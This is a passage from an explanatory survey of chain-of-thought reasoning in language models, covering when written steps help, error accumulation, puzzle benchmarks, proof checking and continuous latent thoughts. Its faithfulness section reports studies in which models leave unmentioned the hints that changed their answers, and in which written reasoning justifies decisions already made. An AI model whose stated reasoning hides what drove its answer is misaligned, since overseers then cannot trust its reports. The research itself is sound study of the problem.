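A model can also use its tokens to write many short chains and take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with writing one long chain on a search problem. The model receives two separate graphs of the same shape, with a starting point in one and a possible end point in each. It has to decide which end point is connected to the starting point.

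If fixed-depth circuits cannot solve graph connectivity, a vote among any polynomial number of constant-length chains does barely better than guessing. Voting adds no depth, because a circuit can run all the short chains in parallel and count their answers. A single chain of polynomial length, however, can solve the problem by searching the graph.

For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. Their graphs are rows of junctions, with two routes from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. If the row has *d* stretches between junctions and the shorter route along each has *l* edges, the shortest path has *ld* edges. A search with slightly more than 2*ld* lookups almost always succeeds. With clearly fewer than 1.5*ld* lookups, a chain has to be lucky at unusually many junctions, and its advantage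 over guessing shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. The number of short chains needed for a reliable vote among them therefore grows exponentially with *d*.

They also trained four-layer transformers on similar graphs with dead ends added. A network that learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, found a valid path every time on graphs of depth five. One that learned to write only the shortest path never found a valid path. It couldn't identify the right branch before following it, and a random walk would take the shortest path once in 768 attempts on average. At that rate, a 50% chance of at least one success would require more than 500 chains. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters followed the same general pattern on a smaller graph. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and with fewer tokens, voting across more chains hardly helped.

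The exponential gap depends on how far the network can search in one pass. A network that had learned the doubling method could reach well beyond the neighbours of one point. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that transformers behave as their simplified model assumes. They also found that once chains are long enough, generating more chains can be a better use of tokens than lengthening them.

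### Separating depth from extra information

Training on a chain of thought gives a network more depth and also shows it the correct intermediate result at every step. Li and colleagues separated these effects by training transformers in three ways. The first group learned only the answer. The second also learned to predict the intermediate results while reading the problem, but could not read its predictions back. The third wrote the intermediate results as a chain of thought. The second and third groups were trained on the same intermediate results, but only the third gained depth.

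The experiments used four tasks. One was to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by seven, which a fixed-depth network can do. The others were to combine shuffles of five objects, evaluate a circuit gate by gate, and square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a prime. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitable large numbers, no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another.

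On addition, shallow networks without a chain did well at moderate lengths, but those with one did better on longer problems. On the three serial tasks, networks with a chain beat networks that learned the intermediate results but didn't read them back. This held in every comparison, and the gap was largest in shallow networks. Accuracy on shuffles without a chain was mostly around 20%, which is chance for five objects. A single layer with a chain was enough for repeated squaring. The numbers in the squaring task were below 1,000, too small for the cryptographers' conjecture to apply, but the comparison still shows that feeding results back matters more here than learning what they are.

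### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

Researchers began having language models write such steps because it worked, before this theory existed. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad". In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make models write steps, and named the method chain of thought. Kojima and colleagues then found that models would write steps if the prompt only told them to think step by step.

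Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined where this prompting helps. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In the published comparisons, written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

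The theory of serial depth predicts roughly this pattern, since the tasks that gained are those in which each operation works on the result of another. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan, and found that written steps helped mainly with the latter. Models did better still when they wrote the plan and passed it to a conventional solver, which carried out the steps for these problems more reliably than the models did in text.

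The models in that study wrote steps because they were prompted to. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, typically by rewarding correct answers, and the gains have spread to more kinds of task. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained on reasoning with models trained on plain answers. On general open-ended questions, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters came within 1.4 points of a plain-answer model with 14 billion, and in mathematics it did better. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), written steps raised one large model's score for detecting sarcasm from 53.7 to 60.6.

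Even single-hop questions now benefit from written reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they have stored but cannot state directly. They recover less than 20% of the facts they don't appear to have stored, which suggests that they are recalling answers rather than inferring them. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two causes. The extra tokens give the model more room to compute regardless of their content, much as filler tokens do, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Training can also improve recall. When researchers rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions, its exact-match score rose by 27.1 points, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

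A higher score with reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of serial depth than it was in 2024. The gain from reasoning also varies widely between models. *ActuBench* (2026) found an average gain of about 3.5 points across six pairs of models on difficult actuarial questions. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 85% to 98%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by two points.

### Where written steps lower accuracy

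Writing out steps can make a model perform worse when a task depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) tested models on tasks from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they deliberate. Models also did worse with a chain of thought at learning statistical patterns implicitly, recognising images, and learning categories with exceptions. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that immediate answers beat written reasoning by an average of 5.1 points on nine tests in which a model has to infer a rule from examples. The gap was largest for puzzles made of symbols. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought brought large gains on symbolic tasks, but those tasks mostly supplied the rules, so the model only had to apply them.

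Simple classification shows a similar division. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), turning reasoning on helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on a task with many emotion categories. On film reviews, which were classified only as positive or negative, models trained or set to reason scored 86.7 on average, compared with 91.5 for their non-reasoning counterparts.

Writing more can also lower accuracy on tasks where some writing helps. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), collects studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the decline to the limited capacity of attention.

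The decline is not universal. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no such effect on standard arithmetic tests, so it used new tasks designed to produce one. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that reasoning on easy questions made Qwen3 models less accurate, though it did make them slower.

In logic, the result can depend on what counts as correct. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 short arguments, some of which were valid in textbook logic but unacceptable to most people. One such argument goes from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside". Reasoning models were almost perfect when logic and everyday judgement agreed. On arguments like this one they nearly always followed logic, so their answers were logically correct but matched everyday judgement close to 0%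 of the time. Ordinary models that wrote a chain of thought often came closer to everyday judgement. Both groups wrote steps, so the difference probably comes from their training.

### Whether training finds a procedure that extends

The constructions of Li and colleagues and of Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem length in their experiments, so they didn't test whether a network could solve problems longer than those it was trained on.

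Training can lengthen a chain that is too short. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a network that wrote a direct path through the graph and trained it further on its own answers that contained valid paths. After four rounds on graphs of depth three, the share of valid paths had risen from 21% to 92%. The chains had become longer and included backtracking, which never appeared in the original training text. The network's layers could carry out this longer procedure, whereas writing a direct path had required looking too far ahead.

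Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, can train a one-layer transformer without position vectors to follow a step-by-step procedure. The network reads instructions that link variables, such as "b is a after this change", and writes each variable's value in turn. It learns to do this even when the changes are shuffles of five objects. This is the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC0, if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

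How well the learned procedure extends to longer problems depends on how many different changes lead from one state to another. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other, and a network trained on short dial problems can solve much longer ones. When the problem is to track a ball under one of five cups, 24 different shuffles would move it from the first cup to the second, and the network extends only to a fixed multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. To write the next value, the network has to find the last value it wrote and the next instruction. In the cup problems, other instructions draw some of its attention, increasingly so as the text grows. Training the network on its own chains overcomes this limit, because at each stage it can solve problems twice as long as those it has just learned from.

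Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, reach a more pessimistic result for text with a fixed set of symbols. They idealise training as a process that favours simple networks that fit every chain up to some length. Under this idealisation, with standard position encodings, a chain of thought that reliably extends to longer problems can solve only problems in TC0. The network could still express a solution to harder problems, but training on short examples would not guarantee a solution that works on longer ones.

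The trouble arises when a network that simulates a computer has to find a particular memory cell in its text, and then find the latest of several values it has written for that cell. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem with signposts, unique tokens that label the cells. For the second, the network records changes, such as "0 to 1", instead of just the new value. If a cell that started at 0 has changed to 1 twice and back to 0 once, it must now hold 1. The network can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the most recent entry. They prove that, with both devices and an unlimited supply of signposts, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, with a chain that grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

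They tested this by training six-layer transformers on problems of up to 30 or 50 symbols, then testing them on problems twice as long. The networks solved parity at twice the training length when the chain recorded changes, but failed with an ordinary chain. On shuffles of five objects, signposts extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three runs for each format, so they show what training can achieve rather than its typical result. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models on problems of up to 30 symbols.

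The two proofs are compatible because Huang and colleagues give every step its own variable name, so their set of symbols grows with the problem. Kraus and colleagues call the two results complementary. A real model has a fixed maximum text length, so a finite supply of labels would be enough. Finding a suitable format is harder for ordinary problems, where it may be unclear what the cells and their values are. The rule chain from A to D is easier because a letter stays proved once the model has proved it, so there are no outdated values to confuse the model. A long chain would still need a distinct name for every letter, and the model would have to find the right name each time.

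## Where written reasoning is unused or goes wrong

A language model can also write out steps that it doesn't need. Its hidden states may already contain the answer before it writes anything, and the text then leads up to that answer. When the model does need the steps, a mistake in one can make every later step that depends on it wrong.

### Altering the text to see whether the answer changes

A model that scores higher with a chain of thought may not have used the particular steps it wrote. Researchers test this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed several such tests at Anthropic and applied them to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

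The simplest way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the missing part made no difference. On algebra word problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model could nearly always have skipped the reasoning and given the same answer.

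Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Here the answer clearly depended on the written step. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it.

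Accuracy hardly changed when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit of writing it out didn't come from a code hidden in the exact wording. Dots in place of the text didn't improve accuracy, which matches other early experiments with filler tokens.

Written reasoning can also influence an answer without improving it. On logic questions from China's civil service exam, the reasoning influenced answers more than on any other question set except algebra, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

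The model in these experiments was prompted to think step by step and wrote about four sentences per question. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, which learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. But researchers still use the same tests.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and an accurate account of the reasoning would mention the hint. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it is accurate in this sense.

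Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the new scoring counted more responses as acknowledgements.

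The scoring method alone can considerably change the measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint. Young's main method counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning appeared to depend on the hint, while a second method also accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes". When the hint was a professor's opinion, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% under the first method and 97.3% under the second. We can conclude that models often omit something that influenced them, but no single percentage describes how often.

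How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

These tests measure whether the text is a complete account of what influenced the answer, not whether the model needed the text. A model could depend on every line of a long calculation and still omit that it was given a hint about which result to expect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) separates the two by planting a hint inside the reasoning of three open models and measuring how often an expected element then disappears from the answer. As the title indicates, the planted text affects the answer, but the models don't report it.

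### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Cutting off a model's written reasoning at many points, and making it answer immediately each time, shows roughly when it arrives at its answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this in 11 languages with three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. At each cut, they also checked whether the right number had already appeared in the text.

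On school word problems in English, French and Chinese, about 20% of first attempts were right with no reasoning text at all. Accuracy then rose as the model saw more of its own reasoning, and many of the new correct answers came before the text contained the number. Liu and colleagues summarise this in a score that averages accuracy over all the cuts and discounts answers that the model could have copied from the text:

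| Language | School word problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The figures are for the largest model. The competition problems come from AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. Early answers almost disappeared on the harder problems in every language. The score also falls when a model solves fewer problems overall, so greater dependence on the text may not explain the whole drop.

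Some early answers came from memory. Liu and colleagues took the school problems that a model could solve without reasoning text and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the edited problems, although that answer was still correct for about a tenth of them. When they reworded the problems instead, it solved 81%. Memorised wording therefore explains only part of the result, and the rest probably comes from inference within the hidden states.

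A fourth model, Nemotron-32B, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its text and then kept checking it. The steps leading to the answer may have been needed to compute it, but the later checking did not change the result. The proportion of each depends on the problem.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence for this dependence in *Reasoning Theater*. They compared MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they predicted the final answer in three ways: probing the hidden states, forcing an immediate answer, and having a separate language model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

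On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text-reading model improved. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so this model's text lagged somewhat behind its hidden states even on hard questions.

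A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has finished computing, but Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on MMLU, the easier benchmark, was therefore unnecessary for the answer. The remaining text at least partly reflected the model's computation, since passages in which the model backtracked or reconsidered occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted considerably.

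How difficult a question is depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe could predict the answer to an MMLU question earlier in larger models, and the probe for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance. Lanham and colleagues had found the same pattern in addition problems, where written reasoning changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add and when the model was smaller. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) adds weaker evidence from mathematics questions, where models referred to a hint more often on harder question sets and when the hint was an equation instead of a bare answer.

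A model's decision can also precede its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's hidden states whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Shifting the hidden states towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

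This is not a general rule. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to act or abstain, and measures how well a probe predicts that decision, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe scored no more than 0.68, about the same as a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. This rise suggests that the model decided late, but *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at the end of the reasoning may pick up information copied from the text.

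### Training on traces from other problems

If the content of the steps matters, training a network on irrelevant steps should harm its performance. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training networks from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Some networks learned to write only the path. Others learned to write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, before the path. The trace lists the cells A* considers and the estimated length of a route through each. A third group trained on traces swapped between mazes, so each maze had its correct path but the trace from a different maze.

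The networks with swapped traces did slightly better than those with correct traces, and far better than those with none. Further training with rewards for correct paths raised the swapped-trace networks' accuracy to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for networks that had learned from correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed swapped and correct traces. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as they became the majority. The researchers conclude that consistent traces help more than meaningful ones.

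Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a group that includes two researchers from the maze study, got a different result with arithmetic word problems. Their networks learned from problems with up to 15 operations and then also had to solve longer ones. The table compares the two studies:

| Text before the answer in training | Mazes | Arithmetic, 15 operations | Arithmetic, 20 operations |
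|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Correct trace | 79.9% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Trace from another problem | 83.3% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| Correct trace with a scrambled opening | Not tested | 98.5% | 83.9% |

Always answering zero would score about 15% on the arithmetic problems, so swapped traces were nearly useless on the long ones. With swapped traces, the network still solved problems of up to four operations almost every time, presumably because it could do so without the text. The average over all training lengths, 81.7%, does not show this difference.

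The two tasks may differ because their answers take different forms. A path through a maze takes many steps to write, so the network can work out each move as it writes the answer, and it may also analyse the maze while writing the irrelevant trace. In the arithmetic task the answer is a single number, so any intermediate results have to come before it. Neither study tested this explanation.

The scrambled traces show that text can be useful without being readable. Puduppully and colleagues put the words and numbers of the first sentences in random order and left the remaining sentences intact. None of the traces passed as a valid derivation, but accuracy was as high as with clean traces. The scrambled part still contained the relevant names and values, so the content may still have mattered. When they scrambled 30% of the sentences, accuracy at 20 operations fell to 43.5%.

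Even training on correct traces did not guarantee valid reasoning. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. With 23 operations, the share was 31.6%, and just over half of these invalid traces contained no error in grammar or arithmetic. A typical error was reading the wrong quantity from the problem, which can still give the correct answer if two quantities have the same value.

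*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the group behind the maze study, adds a question-answering experiment in which models trained on incorrect traces outscored those trained on correct ones. The paper uses such results to argue that we shouldn't read a model's intermediate text as a record of thinking. Puduppully and colleagues instead infer that the text's meaning matters when problems get longer, although text can help without being a valid derivation.

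The arithmetic results support this more limited conclusion. Experiments with swapped traces show that a network can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but a network trained on relevant text may still use its content. Lanham and colleagues showed that some models do by inserting mistakes into the text.

### How errors accumulate

When every step must be right, a long chain needs very reliable steps. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%.

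Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest chain that a model can complete with a given probability *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. For the same chance of success, it can take about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore allow chains ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. LeCun had used the same reasoning in a 2023 talk to argue that models that write one token after another are "doomed".

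The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. The result can change considerably if any of these assumptions is changed. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, with steps that are always right, and half are hard, with steps that are right 98% of the time. Average accuracy is still 99%, but the model completes about 57% of 100-step chains because the errors are concentrated in the hard problems. If errors are independent but the model corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of the chains.

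Accuracy per step can also fall as a chain proceeds, which makes long chains harder than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered immediately. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

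Part of the decline came from the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and checked whether the model correctly updated the previous total at turn 100, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the earlier turns contained, the more often the model made a new one. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text as it began, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more.

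Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning in each turn did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a faulty pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the model work through each new turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns altogether helped models that didn't write out their reasoning, but telling them to check their work was not enough.

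In a second experiment, each model received many words at once and had to return only the final total. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models handled no more than six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-accuracy formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Addition doesn't inherently need many dependent steps, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment measures how reliably a model carries out a long procedure, not how much serial depth the problem requires.

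### The dispute over puzzles

These results bear on a controversy that began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). This study by Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

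On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as those with it. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired general problem-solving abilities.

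*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test itself had caused many of the failures. In one of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people, but the study counted every failure to solve it as an error. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. This objection is sound, so the unsolvable versions of the river puzzle don't count as evidence.

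Lawsen's objection about length is less convincing. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution for 12 disks fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, yet most models failed before nine. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have reached the limit at seven or eight disks. After readers pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen argued instead that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures. But *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached, and concludes that the limit was not the main constraint.

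Lawsen also had several models write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. This shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out themselves. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it from training.

Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation, that the models had the right plan but made mistakes in executing it. Under the formula for accumulating errors, each extra disk roughly squares the probability of success, because it doubles the number of moves and adds one. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Accuracy on whole puzzles would appear to collapse even though accuracy per move hadn't changed. Execution errors also explain why having the algorithm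 didn't help, but not why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew.

Later models can carry out much longer procedures. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in the addition task, more than twice the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, although adding numbers and moving disks are different skills. The limit that Shojaee and colleagues observed in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a permanent one.

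### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now provides much stronger evidence about long chains of inference than puzzles do. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. Later in October, the company released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans reported in November that a committee of five outside experts had accepted the proof. The committee also said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof builds on. At the end of November, Anthropic published cryptography results by an internal Claude model, with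 proofs checked in the programming language Lean, according to The Record.

The proof checker Lean accepts a line of a proof only if it follows from the definitions and earlier lines by fixed rules. If a model can run such a checker while it works, errors don't have to accumulate. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and each attempt at a step has an independent 90% chance of being right. Without checking, the chance of getting every step right is less than one in 10^45. If the checker rejects every faulty attempt and the model can try each step up to ten times, the chance of failing anywhere in the proof is about one in ten million.

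A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, and it can check only proofs written in a formal language it supports. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with such proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, a small mistake that can invalidate every step after it.

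A model that can check each step still has to find the proof. Thousands of valid steps may lead nowhere, so it has to try different routes and abandon the ones that fail. It may also have to choose which problems to pursue. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. A finished proof leaves out the failed attempts, so finding it may have taken much more inference than its length suggests.

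## Feeding hidden states back in place of words

A model that writes out its reasoning carries only one word forward from each step. It could instead take its whole hidden state as the next input. Researchers call a hidden state used this way a continuous thought. Like a written word, a continuous thought enters at the first layer and so adds serial depth, but the model doesn't have to settle on one word.

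### From hidden state to input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method of this kind called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question opens the latent phase, and the network then produces *K* thoughts by the rule

*z*(*k* + 1) = *F*(*x*, *z*(1), …, *z*(*k*)),

where *x* is the question with its marker and *F* gives the last layer's vector at the final position. The first thought, *z*(1), depends on the question alone. After *K* thoughts, a second marker closes the phase and the model writes its answer as usual. It doesn't choose any tokens until the latent phase is over. With six thoughts, a 12-layer network makes seven passes before the first word of its answer, so up to 84 layers can act in sequence.

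### Training without a correct thought to copy

A network learning from text can train on every position at once because the text supplies the correct next token for each, but nobody can supply the correct continuous thoughts. Each thought also depends on the previous one, so the network has to compute them one after another even during training, which loses part of the transformer's speed advantage.

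Coconut starts from written solutions and removes them step by step. Suppose a solution reads "Tom is a terpus", "every terpus is a brimpus", "every brimpus is a lempus". The network first learns to write all three sentences. In the next stage a thought takes the place of the first sentence, and the network learns to write the other two. By the end, only thoughts and the answer remain. For a solution with *M* steps, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss at stage *k*, in slightly different notation, as

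*loss*(*k*) = −log *P*(*s*(*k* + 1), …, *s*(*M*) | *x*, *z*(*k*)),

where *s*(1) to *s*(*M*) are the written steps. Training therefore rewards a thought for making the remaining text easier to predict, whether or not it encodes the sentence it replaced. The stages are essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model on thoughts from the start, it solved 14.4% of a set of school word problems, compared with 16.5% for a model trained to answer immediately.

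*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which one network trains as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. Both answers begin with "The answer is:", and part of the loss is the difference between the student's and the teacher's hidden states at the colon, averaged over all layers. The teacher's hidden states at that point reflect the steps it wrote, so matching them trains the student to reproduce the effect of those steps without writing them out.

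Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's text so that the teacher could not copy the result from it. When they included that step, accuracy on the word problems fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Training without matching hidden states lowered it to 24.5%.

### Accuracy and length

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compared both methods with immediate answers and written steps. They used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles about invented categories like those above, and ProsQA has more branches that lead nowhere. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens and thoughts in brackets:

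| Task | Model | Immediate answer | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | GPT-2 | 16.8% (3) | 41.6% (31) | 33.1% (9) | 42.2% (12) |
| Word problems | Llama | 30.1% (4) | 59.4% (30) | 35.7% (10) | 56.0% (13) |
| ProntoQA | GPT-2 | 87.9% (3) | 99.3% (93) | 99.0% (9) | 95.1% (12) |
| ProntoQA | Llama | 99.8% (3) | 99.6% (86) | 98.8% (9) | 93.6% (12) |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 76.0% (10) | 74.2% (52) | 98.0% (16) | 81.6% (18) |
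| ProsQA | Llama | 87.8% (9) | 95.2% (43) | 97.6% (15) | 99.0% (18) |

Continuous thoughts save many tokens, but on word problems they match written steps in only one case, CODI with GPT-2. Shen and colleagues' own figures agree, with CODI reaching 99% of the accuracy of written steps with GPT-2 and 90% with Llama. On problems with larger numbers, the Llama model solved 12.8% with continuous thoughts and 15.6% with written steps. Llama's score with Coconut on word problems is less certain, because an earlier published figure was about ten points higher.

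*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* suggests that results differ between tasks because choosing a token commits the model to one path. This makes precise calculation possible but makes an early mistake hard to recover from. Arithmetic mostly needs precision, while ProsQA needs the model to avoid wrong paths.

### Several search paths in one vector

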